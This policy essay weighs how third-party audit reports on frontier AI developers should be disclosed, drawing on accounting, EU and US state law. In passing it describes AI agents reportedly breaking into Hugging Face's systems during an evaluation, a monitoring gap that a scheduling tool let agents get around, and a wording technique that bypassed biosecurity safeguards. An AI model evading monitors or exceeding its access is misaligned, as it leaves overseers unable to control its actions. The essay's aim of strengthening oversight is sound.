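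The actual wait can be even longer. The board criticised the quality control of Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting firms, in a May 2008 report but did not publish the criticisms until October 2011.

Permanent secrecy after a successful repair is also harder to justify for AI. Someone reading a PCAOB report can't distinguish a firm that never had a quality-control problem from one that had a dozen and fixed them. That may be acceptable if the reader only wants to know whether the firm is sound now. But an AI developer's past failures are evidence about how it will handle the next model, and other developers could use them to check their own systems. A better version for AI would shorten the repair deadline and publish the finding after the repair, without any details that were still dangerous. Fixing a problem would no longer earn the developer permanent secrecy, but it could still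 announce the problem and the repair together.

### What publication did to audit quality

There is little evidence that publishing criticism of auditors improves their audits. In December 2007, the PCAOB published a disciplinary order against Deloitte and fined it $1 million. *Did the 2007 PCAOB Disciplinary Order against Deloitte Impose Actual Costs on the Firm or Improve Its Audit Quality?* (Boone, Khurana and Raman, 2015) compared Deloitte with the other three largest firms before and after the order. In the three years after the order, Deloitte did worse than its rivals at keeping clients, attracting new ones and raising its fees. But the researchers found no evidence that its audit quality differed from theirs in either period.

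So publication clearly hurt the firm, but it's much less clear that it helped anyone. Deloitte's audits may already have been about as good as other firms', leaving little to improve. The other firms may also have read the order and become more careful, in which case comparing Deloitte with them would hide the benefit. And punishing one firm once is different from routinely publishing inspection results.

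*Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) examined whether companies used the PCAOB's routinely published inspection reports to choose auditors, and concluded that clients didn't see them as a useful signal of quality. Before the PCAOB existed, accounting firms reviewed one another and published the reviewer's overall opinion along with any weaknesses. The PCAOB's public reports contain no overall rating and initially leave out the quality-control criticisms. Although the PCAOB's inspectors were more independent than the earlier reviewers, the public may have ended up knowing less about how the firms differed. This is a serious warning for graded reports, because readers can learn less even when auditors see better evidence.

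Inspection itself seems to do more good. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not, because some countries long refused to let its inspectors in. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The comparison can't separate the effect of the inspection from that of the public report that follows it, but it fits the view that auditors work harder when an expert may check their files, regardless of what the public can read.

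Outside accounting, restaurants offer a test of very short public summaries. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their hygiene inspections. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared the county with the rest of California and estimated that the grades cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the effect disappeared with better data and methods. Southern California had suffered a huge salmonella outbreak just before the grades were introduced, and neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement.

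Customers can still learn from a public summary that a claim is false, even if the summary never changes a developer's behaviour. But supporters of graded reports shouldn't count on the summary alone to make developers safer or auditors more careful.

### When the developer chooses and pays the auditor

Under a graded scheme, most readers must trust an auditor they didn't choose. If the auditor is too friendly with the developer, outside experts could at least catch the weak reasoning in a fully published report. With only an attested summary, they see just the conclusion and a signature, so the auditor's independence matters more than it would if everything were public.

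Brundage and colleagues accept that a rule against paying for favourable results isn't enough, because an auditor may still hope for another contract. They want progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that avoid direct dependence on the audited company. In the meantime, they say, lead auditors should hold no direct shares in the company, and an audit firm shouldn't depend on any one client for a material part of its revenue. Other industries often cap a client's share at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but the paper says AI may need a higher cap because there are so few frontier developers. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators so that they don't become too familiar with the people they assess.

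In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) directly tested changing who pays auditors, though for factories. They worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting plants had to hire and pay their own auditors. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a system in which plants no longer chose their auditors and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Under this system, other staff repeated some of the measurements to check them, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on accuracy.

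Under the ordinary system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit, at plants whose true emissions were often above it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the central fund achieved alone. The repeat measurements may have mattered just as much, and they are harder to copy for AI. Anyone with the right equipment can measure a chimney's smoke again, but a second AI auditor would need the same access as the first and perhaps weeks of work. Assigning auditors at random is also difficult when only a handful of organisations can do the job. But there are far fewer frontier developers than factories in Gujarat, so it might be affordable to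 repeat, say, one audit in five in full.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) divides financial independence into three tasks: separating the payer from the evaluator, collecting the money, and distributing it. Anthropic's current partnership with Accenture does not yet separate payer from evaluator, because Anthropic pays for its own evaluation.

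### A true summary that misleads

A weak attestation can be worse than none. An auditor asked to confirm only that each sentence is accurate could sign the invented public summary, and readers would reasonably trust it more if it were signed.

The remedy depends on what "fair" means, and financial auditors already have a fairly good definition. Under the international standard ISA 810, auditors who report on a summary of a company's accounts must consider whether the summary contains the necessary information, in enough detail, to avoid misleading people in the circumstances. If they had reservations about the full accounts, their report on the summary must mention those reservations. An auditor who applied the same test to the invented summary would have to refuse to sign it, because it omits that the developer's public claim was false.

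ISA 810 also requires the auditor to consider whether readers can obtain the full accounts without undue difficulty, unless the law exempts the company from providing them. A reader who doubts a financial summary can usually look up the rest. An AI audit summary needs to include more of the relevant information because its readers can't do this.

This arrangement would be stronger if the public report listed every public safety claim the auditor tested and labeled each one true, false or undetermined. For the invented audit, the entry might read, "The developer monitors all its internal AI agents: false." This would give attackers little more information than the one-sentence correction suggested earlier, and it would be much harder to soften than a paragraph of prose. A developer could respond by making fewer or vaguer public claims, so the auditor would also need to report on a fixed set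 of questions.

### Arbitration without an arbitrator

Brundage and colleagues would send disputes over redaction to arbitration, but no arbitrator for AI audits exists yet. They recommend that policymakers create a non-profit modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which would set standards subject to government approval and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They expect creating this body to take time because it would require new laws.

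Courts already settle similar disputes. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, a judge can privately inspect a document that a government agency has withheld, and order the agency to release any part it can't justify withholding. The agency has to give reasons even though it knows the subject better than the judge does. An arbitrator for AI audit reports would need similar access to the disputed passage, as well as technical advisers who work for neither side.

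Resolving disputes quickly would be harder. A court case over public records can take years, while a summary of an AI audit may be out of date in months. Someone also has to decide whether readers can see the disputed passage before the arbitrator rules. If it stays hidden, the developer benefits from delay even when it expects to lose. If the auditor may publish at once, a ruling for the developer would come after readers had already seen the passage.

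A reasonable compromise would withhold the disputed passage for a short fixed period, perhaps 14 days, but let the auditor announce immediately that there is a dispute and whether the passage affects the conclusions. If the arbitrator missed the deadline, the auditor could publish the passage, unless it described an unfixed vulnerability or hazardous biology, in which case the arbitrator would set a new date.

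Part of this is already possible, since METR can publicly object to Anthropic's cuts. But a public complaint puts pressure on a developer only if people pay attention, and outsiders who can't see the cut passage have no good way to judge whether the complaint is justified. A developer that has already been through one such complaint without much harm may not worry much about the next.

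## The case for publishing by default with listed exceptions

Under publication by default, auditors publish their findings and methods except for passages that fall under one of a few exceptions, which they and the developer agree on before the audit begins. The developer can invoke an exception but can't add one later. The public gets the full report rather than a summary, with a few redactions, each labeled with the reason for it. Outsiders could then judge a complaint about a redaction more easily, because they could read nearly everything else in the report.

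### The evaluators' open letter

The closest evaluators have come to a joint statement of this view is AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 18, 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. Reuters reported that more than 200 researchers had signed it by October, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. NPR describes the forum as an industry group. Some signatories work for evaluators that would benefit from the conditions, such as METR, SecureBio and Transluce, but all of them signed in a personal capacity.

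The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control. A developer should not own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on the findings. It may still pay for the work, as Anthropic pays Accenture. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the developer's board and report disagreements with one another or with the developer's staff.

The standard for access is what a senior employee doing comparable risk assessments would have. Evaluators would use the same systems, data, tools and offices, and talk to staff one-on-one. The only exception is sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. Even METR's terms at Anthropic probably fall short of this standard, because Anthropic withholds its model architecture.

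The signatories also want protection for evaluators who choose a reasonable method or reach a conclusion the company dislikes, including protection from retaliatory lawsuits and from losing funding after unfavorable findings. In March 2024, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* introduced an earlier open letter that asked companies for legal and technical protections for good-faith research on their models. Embedded evaluators need more than that, since a company can punish them by not inviting them back.

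The letter would have evaluators release findings and evidence "subject only to a time-limited redaction process" that protects critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. It leaves out legal privilege, which Amodei included in his own list. It also has no rule like the one Apollo Research accepted at OpenAI. As thezvi reports, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

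The letter's "time-limited" process could mean that the developer must request redactions quickly, or that the removed passages must eventually be published. The letter also doesn't define "critical" intellectual property or name anyone to decide what qualifies. This is the broadest exception, because a developer could plausibly describe most of its training methods as critical.

### Errors that outsiders can catch

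Auditors make mistakes, and AI auditors work with immature methods. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who studies evaluations, told NPR that evaluations are getting less accurate as AI systems become more complex.

In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI and received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, according to Reuters. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, Mother Jones reports. Their public report disclosed this, so readers could treat the conclusions with more caution.

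Published numbers let readers check an auditor's wording. In the invented audit, the monitor flagged 17 of the 20 harmful-looking actions that the auditor planted on the monitored route, and the public summary said it "performed well". If those 20 actions were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the monitor's true success rate runs from about 64% to 95%, so the monitor might miss more than a third of such actions. A reader who could also see what the auditor planted might notice that all 20 actions deleted files and none copied data out of the company, in which case the test would provide almost no evidence about whether the monitor catches data theft.

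ISED wants evaluators to publish confidence intervals in almost every case, along with how they calculated each measure and how far humans checked any automated scoring.

Outsiders have caught a serious omission by an official tester. Raji and colleagues report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested face recognition software but for years did not measure how accuracy differed between demographic groups. So it missed that the software misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. It began measuring these differences only after Gender Shades, an audit by outside researchers.

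Gender Shades tested products that outsiders could access, but nobody outside a developer can test its internal monitoring. Outsiders who want to check an audit of that monitoring have only the auditor's account of the method, which makes publishing it more important.

Few members of the public would read a full audit report. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten experts for *Audit Cards* and concluded that auditors use evaluation reports more than policymakers do, partly because policymakers lack the time and technical background. This is a fair objection to strong claims about public scrutiny, but other auditors are the most likely to find an error, and under a graded scheme most of them would see only the summary.

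### People who never agreed to the risk

Supporters of publication argue that people are entitled to know about a serious risk that someone else imposes on them, even if they can do little about it. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in the evaluation that OpenAI's agents were taking when they broke into its systems, and the next victim could be a hospital. People can often act on what they learn. A hospital that knew a developer left 38% of its agents' actions unmonitored might tighten its own defences or complain to its representatives.

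Raji and colleagues also point out that companies' audits of themselves tend to address the concerns of regulators and customers. A company that sells policing software, for example, is likely to put the police's concerns first, although the people who live where the police use it may want something different. An audit report that only customers can read has a similar problem.

The objection that people need protection more than information is a good one where an inspector has the records and the power to act on them. Airline passengers don't read maintenance records, but they are safe because an inspector does and can ground the aircraft. Where nobody has similar power over an AI developer, secrecy leaves the people at risk without protection or warning.

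The argument from entitlement is a much stronger reason to publish findings than to publish methods. The hospital needs to know that the monitoring has a large gap, but not which scheduling tool gets around the monitoring.

### Whether publicity makes companies act

Public audits have sometimes forced companies to change. Raji and colleagues credit outside investigations of algorithms with voluntary moratoriums, successful lawsuits, congressional hearings, and recalls or radical redesigns of products. But these are famous cases, and audits that change nothing rarely become famous. Raji and colleagues also cite a study in which food businesses complied better when their inspection results had to be public, but the research on restaurant grades described earlier is less encouraging.

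The best count for frontier AI comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026. They collected 449 reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings. They classified 211 of these as adverse results that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

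The researchers then looked at 179 findings that met their preset criteria for significant risk. For each, they searched for a specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found no such response in 154 cases (86%). They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

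All of these findings were already public, so publication doesn't guarantee a visible response. It may still prompt responses that outsiders can't detect. A company that quietly retrained its model, or credited the fix to its own staff, would count among the 86%, so the true share of ignored findings could be much lower. Public documents can't show how much lower. The study also can't show whether a company would have acted faster on a private report, because it has no comparable set of private findings.

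Supporters of publication can fairly answer that nobody could have done this count if the reports had been secret. But the result suggests they should ask for more than publication. Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and conclude that formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up could make companies act more consistently. A simple procedure would require the developer to publish, within 30 days of the report, what it will change for each finding and by when. The auditor would then test the repair and publish the result.

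### When the auditor is captured

A captured auditor is one that has come to serve the company it audits. If its report is secret, the main reader is that company, which benefits from the capture and is unlikely to complain. Outsiders can't tell a captured auditor from an honest one, because in both cases they learn only that an audit took place.

Raji and colleagues give examples from companies that sell automated hiring tools. HireVue commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, controlled its scope and handled public communication of the results. ORCAA reviewed the documentation for just one of HireVue's candidate assessments and did not independently test its data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Pymetrics, which also sells hiring tools, helped frame its auditors' questions, and its contract restricted how much of the results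 they could share.

In an older case, an analysis of monitoring audits by the accounting firm PwC found that they had omitted several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. Because the audits were confidential, other researchers and campaign groups could not check them. Raji and colleagues conclude that an audit may be no different in practice from a self-audit if the company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards.

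Publishing a report puts the auditor's reputation at risk, because rivals can look for weak reasoning in it and, after an accident, anyone can check whether the auditor should have found the cause. There is little direct evidence that this risk makes audits more accurate. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors with public recognition for accuracy tended to produce more accurate audits, especially when they had conflicts of interest, but an award for accuracy is quite different from a published report.

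A captured auditor can also publish a report so vague that it contains nothing to criticise. Readers therefore need to know who chose and paid the auditor, what the auditor saw, and how long the work took. Staufer and colleagues checked 20 reports on frontier AI systems from 2023 to 2025 for such details, scoring each report on nine items as 0 (no information), 1 (minimal information) or 2 (a comprehensive account). The scores measure openness rather than quality, so a report could get full marks on the item about review by admitting that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why.

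Only 7 of the 20 reports specified the auditors' resources, such as their level of access to the model, computing power or time. Only 3 covered how the company selected the auditors, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. None scored above 1 on either item. Reports did better on the scope of the evaluation, averaging 1.25, compared with 0.35 for resources and 0.15 for selection, conflicts and contracts.

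The overall result looks worse when developers' own reports are separated from outsiders' reports. Seven of the 20 reports came from outsiders (METR, Apollo Research and government institutes). Three of those seven gave some information about resources, but none scored a point for selection, conflicts or contracts. The three reports that scored on these came from developers, and they mostly discussed contracts with people hired to provide a human comparison for the model. The zero for all seven outside reports is hard to dismiss, although small differences mean little with so few reports and a three-point scale.

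Some signs of improvement have appeared since then. The open letter lists METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, SecureBio's principles and an evaluation by Transluce as early uses of the AEF-1 standard. But these three organizations are probably among the more open evaluators, so their work is weak evidence about the typical report.

More recent work on funding is less encouraging. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and their funders. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves, and some outside evaluators received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. The paper covers only funding that evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss some of the most important conflicts of interest.

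Much of this evidence comes from people who favour more openness. Casper co-wrote both *Audit Cards* and the Belfer study, and signed the open letter. Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the paper by Raji and colleagues, also signed it. This doesn't make their counts wrong, and a sceptic can repeat the work because they published their methods.

### A list of exceptions

ISED already recommends withholding hazardous datasets, attack methods that would help malicious people, and test questions that might end up in training data. Adding unfixed vulnerabilities and personal data gives a workable starting list:

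| Exception | What the auditor may leave out | What the auditor must still publish | When the exception ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfixed vulnerabilities | The affected component and the steps for exploiting it | That there is a flaw, how serious it is, and when the developer learned of it | After a successful repair, or at a fixed deadline unless an outside reviewer extends it |
| Hazardous knowledge | Instructions, prompts or data that would help someone cause serious harm | The result, the scope of the test and who judged the answers | When an outside reviewer decides that the danger has passed, which may be never |
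| Live test questions | Questions and answers still in use | How the auditor wrote and checked them, a few retired examples, and the scores with their uncertainty | When the auditor retires the test |
| Personal data | Names, private messages and customer records | What staff knew and when, with job titles if these don't identify anyone | Usually never |

Each exception removes details but leaves the conclusion in place. In the invented audit, the list would keep the scheduling tool's name secret until the repair and the engineers' names secret permanently. Readers would still learn about the 38%, the failed test and the false public claim. The auditor should also say how many passages fall under each exception, since a report with two removals for personal data is different from one with 60 for unfixed vulnerabilities.

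If the announcement alone could lead attackers to a flaw, the auditor might delay the announcement too, but only briefly, as software security researchers often do.

The list omits trade secrets, but any usable list probably needs an exception for intellectual property, which the signatories of the open letter accept. Without one, auditors would have to publish the source code or training data behind a finding, and developers would probably respond by showing auditors as little as possible. The exception is hard to limit, though, because almost anything inside an AI company can be valuable to a competitor.

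The exception for trade secrets could be fairly narrow. The developer would have to show that a specific detail is secret and would help a competitor, and the auditor would still publish the finding with as much of the reasoning as possible. The exception might expire after 12 months, because the field moves so fast that many secrets won't be worth keeping for longer, but the developer could extend it by showing that the detail was still valuable.

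Even with this exception, the scheme would be more open than audits in most other industries. Raji and colleagues describe ten third-party audit schemes, only three of which require auditors to make the contents public in some form. Those three cover nursing homes, drugs already on the market and greenhouse gas emissions in California. They propose a register of audit results with summaries, available either to everyone or to people who pass a check, which would disclose much less than full publication.

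Supporters of fuller publication can reply that those industries have the agreed criteria that AI auditors still lack, so their readers need less explanation.

Writing a publishable account of every method also takes time away from the audit. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a particular burden for small organisations and urgent evaluations. SecureBio had only four business days to evaluate Astra, and spending two of them writing would have halved the time left for the evaluation. An auditor in that position could publish the findings and the limits on its access first, and add the full method a month later.

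### When the method is the hazard

Suppose an auditor tests whether a model's safeguards stop it from helping someone make a dangerous virus. The auditor finds a way of wording questions that gets around the safeguards in 14 of 20 attempts, and two virologists confirm that the answers would be useful. The developer blocks the technique, and the auditor then succeeds in only 1 of 20 attempts. But the technique also works on other companies' models, including some that anyone can download, and developers can't fix the copies people already have.

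This case is invented, but it shows a real problem with the list. The exception for unfixed vulnerabilities would end once the vulnerability was fixed, and publishing the method would then help people attack all the other models. So the exception for hazardous knowledge has to take priority, perhaps permanently. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that participants at a meeting of evaluators noted this tension between openness about methods and limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities, and what to share remains an open question.

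The public report could still give the results before and after the repair, describe the virologists' qualifications and explain how they judged the answers. It should say that the technique works on other models, but probably not which ones. ISED warns that even a general description can let readers infer the technique, so "the auditor used an unusual way of wording questions" may be about as much as the report can safely say. The auditor would send the full method privately to the affected developers and government institutes that can protect it.

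People exposed to the risk would get a warning, and the developer would face some pressure to keep the repair working. But outsiders could no longer check the method, and letting them check it was one of the main reasons to publish. They couldn't tell whether the auditor had discovered a serious flaw or had counted answers found in any biology textbook.

A second evaluator could repeat the test under the same confidentiality rules. The developer shouldn't choose that evaluator, because a captured auditor could then get a friendly colleague to confirm its work. The public report would name the second evaluator and give its result, including any disagreement. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests organising assessments around the developer's specific safety claims, which would let both evaluators state whether the same claim was true. For example, both could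 publish that the claim "Our safeguards prevent the model from giving useful help with dangerous viruses" was false before the repair, without revealing the method.

The developer also shouldn't decide alone that a method is hazardous. Otherwise, it could easily hide any embarrassing biology or cybersecurity test by calling the method hazardous. The auditor could make the first decision, using criteria published before the audit, and the second evaluator could challenge it. If they disagreed, the method would stay secret until an outside reviewer had examined it, because a mistaken publication would be much harder to correct than an unnecessary delay.

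## The case for giving governments the full report by law

Anyone who reviews a disputed redaction has to see the disputed passage, and a government regulator is an obvious choice of reviewer. This proposal would legally require the developer to send the regulator the full report, while the public would get a reduced version. Brundage and colleagues would also send some regulators the full report, but under a voluntary scheme that a developer can decline to join.

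### What a regulator can do with it

If a customer thinks a report leaves something out and asks the developer about it, the developer can refuse to answer. A regulator with the right legal powers can order the developer to hand over the missing material and fine it for refusing. In the invented audit, where the auditor could only record the developer's refusal to share one project's logs, a regulator with those powers could demand the logs.

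Governments can also punish people who leak. Under the US Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's secrets without authorisation faces dismissal and up to a year in prison. EU officials have a duty of secrecy that continues after they leave office. By contrast, a developer whose auditor leaks its secrets usually has to sue.

Probably the best argument for the proposal is that a regulator with both the full and redacted reports can compare them. If the developer blacks out the 38% figure as a trade secret, the regulator can see that a competitor would learn almost nothing from it.

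### Full reports for the EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Under that chapter, a developer writes a report on each model that covers its risks, its safeguards and the reasons for releasing it. The developer gives the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on sale in the EU. The developer can take up to 15 business days longer if it supplies an interim report and the AI Office accepts that it is acting in good faith. It can't redact the AI Office's copy unless national security law requires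 it to.

The public gets much less. The developer publishes a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce the largest risks, and can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The developer writes this report itself, so it isn't an audit report. It has to include any available reports from outside evaluators, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow, so a strict enough agreement could keep an evaluator's findings out. The AI Office has other ways to get them, since the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026 the Commission can also fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

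Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, request only the information they strictly need, keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion limits what a hacker could steal, but it makes it harder for officials to notice that a developer has promised the same fix three years in a row. The Code partly makes up for this by having developers keep their own records for at least ten years after a model's release.

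### The precedent of online platforms

The EU already runs a similar system for large online platforms and search engines. Its Digital Services Act requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's overall opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it is negative or positive with comments, the company has one month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't and what it will do instead.

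The company must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. It can remove confidential information, as well as details that would expose serious security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. It must then send the complete report to the Commission and a national regulator, with its reasons for each removal.

This shows that a law can require two versions of an audit report and that large companies will comply. The first 19 services came under these rules in late August 2023, and most published their first audit reports about 15 months later, in November 2024.

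*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova and colleagues, 2026) examined how selected audits tested three duties: limits on profiling children, openness about how platforms recommend content, and limits on using sensitive data to target advertisements. It found that methods varied considerably between auditors and often lacked technical depth. Sending the complete report to a regulator doesn't solve this problem, because it restores the passages removed from the published version but can't add tests the auditor never ran.

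Companies also publish their own risk assessments under the act. In March 2025, a group of civil society organisations coordinated by the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe complained that the first batch contained too little data for outsiders to judge whether the companies' safeguards worked. The Commission, unlike these organisations, can demand such data.

### What American states receive

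American legislators have considered giving states the full audit report, but have backed away from it. SB 1047, which the California Legislature passed in 2024, would have required annual audits, given the state's attorney general the unredacted report on request, and exempted the report from public-records law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes its successor, SB 53, as much narrower.

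California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, doesn't require audits. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model that covers how far outside evaluators were involved (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They can redact these documents where necessary, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows.

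New York similarly scaled back its requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a version of the act that required annual independent audits and let two state bodies see developers' safety protocols without redactions. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act has no audit requirement. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

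The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies California's redaction rules almost word for word. It also lets a new office in the state's financial regulator consider further reporting requirements. New York might therefore be able to ask developers for more without passing another law, although the amendment doesn't mention audit reports.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From January 1, 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the act's rules on safety frameworks and reporting.

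| | EU Code of Practice | EU Digital Services Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document | Developer's report on each model | Annual audit report on a large platform or search engine | Developer's safety framework and model reports | Developer's safety framework and model reports | Annual audit report on the developer |
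| Who must receive it in full | AI Office, unless national security law requires redactions | European Commission and a national regulator | No government body | No government body | No government body |
| What the public gets | A summary, where necessary to assess or reduce the largest risks | The report, with removals | The documents, with redactions | The documents, with redactions | A high-level summary and the redacted report |
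| Grounds for redaction | Keeping safeguards effective; sensitive commercial information | Confidential information; security of the service; public security; harm to users | Trade secrets; the developer's cybersecurity; public safety; national security; other laws | Same as California | Same as California |
| Must the developer explain redactions? | Not to the public | Yes, to the regulators | Yes, in the published version, as far as secrecy allows | Same as California | Same as California |
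| How long the developer keeps the original | At least 10 years after the model's release | At least 3 years for documents supporting risk assessments | 5 years | 5 years | As long as the model is deployed, plus 5 years |

The EU gives its regulators the full document, while the American states give the public an explanation of each redaction. A better law would require both, since they don't conflict.

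### The redacted copy in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lets the auditor see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the same redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the arrangement the same way.

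If either office asks for the report, the developer must provide access, but again with redactions. The state therefore has no better way than a journalist to tell whether the developer redacted the report honestly. The act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, even though it never requires a developer to give the state one.

Suppose this law applied to the developer in the invented audit, and its safety framework included the false claim that it monitors all its agents. The auditor would have to report the monitoring gap if it was a material deviation from the framework. The developer could reasonably redact the name of the scheduling tool to protect its cybersecurity. It might also try to redact the 38% figure and the email showing engineers had known about the gap since March.

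The act forbids false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its framework, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The March email is therefore the evidence the attorney general would most need. He could sue and ask the court to order the developer to produce the original, which it must keep, but he would have to decide whether to sue before reading it.

The penalties are also small. A first violation costs at most $1 million, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer the law covers. Later violations cost up to $3 million each.

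All three states do receive some confidential information. Large developers must send them summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, usually every three months. These summaries could warn a state about a serious problem, but the developer writes them, so they can't replace an auditor's report.

### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026, California enacted two laws about AI auditors. One of them, AB 1405, requires anyone who sells or conducts certain AI audits to be registered with the state from 2029, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

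Auditors will have to avoid conflicts of interest, and the public will be able to report misconduct. The auditor must give the audited company a report with a signed statement that the audit followed the law. The CalMatters summary includes no duty to publish that report or file it with the state.

SB 813 creates a category of state-approved assessors called independent verification organisations. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's sponsor, describes the scheme as voluntary. Each organisation will report annually to a state agency and the legislature, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). These annual reports might reveal problems common across the industry, but the summary does not mention any duty to hand over reports on individual companies.

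These laws could make auditors more trustworthy, but they don't give California the full report. Even if a regulator knows that an auditor is registered, it still can't check what the developer removed from the report.

The White House Accord doesn't specify how to conduct the independent evaluation it calls for or whether the government would see the results. Illinois would let developers follow a federal law instead of its own, but only if that law required audits at least roughly equivalent to those in SB 315.

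### Hackers and records requests

Governments also lose secrets. In 2016, hackers broke into the system through which companies file documents with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and stole unpublished earnings announcements, which traders used to make more than $4 million. In January 2024, an intruder got into a US government system that held security plans and vulnerability assessments, which the law had required chemical plants to submit. The agency responsible found no evidence that the intruder had copied anything.

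A collection of AI audit reports would be an even more attractive target, because one break-in could expose the weaknesses of every major developer. Threatening officials with prison would not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the reports.

The best reply is that a regulator can have the right to see everything without storing it all. Officials could read the most dangerous passages at the developer's office and keep a copy that omits them. In the invented audit, the regulator could check the scheduling tool's name on site and take away a copy without it, so anyone who stole that copy would not learn from it how to bypass the monitor.

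Public-records laws are easier to deal with, because legislators can write exemptions. California, New York and Illinois all exempt reports of serious safety incidents and the confidential risk summaries. But New York's office can forward reports to other government bodies, and the state can exempt the forwarded copies only from its own records law. A federal agency that received a report would have to rely on the exemptions in federal law, including one for trade secrets.

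If a state exempts the whole audit report from public disclosure, a judge may have no reason to examine it passage by passage, as judges can under the federal Freedom of Information Act. The public would then never see more than the developer's redacted version. A better exemption would cover only the passages that the regulator agrees are sensitive.

### Whether anyone would read the reports

A regulator that files the report unread gives the public false comfort. State emergency agencies know a lot about floods and fires, but probably employ few people who can judge a test of an AI monitor. Expertise is also expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the responsible agency expected an earlier version of the bill to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, just to register auditors and handle complaints about them.

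However, there are few large developers. If ten of them each filed one report a year as long as the 61-page report that METR and Redwood gave OpenAI, a regulator would receive 610 pages, which two or three specialists could read carefully. Checking the evidence behind the reports would take many more people, but the regulator could do this for one or two developers a year, chosen partly at random so that none could rule out an inspection.

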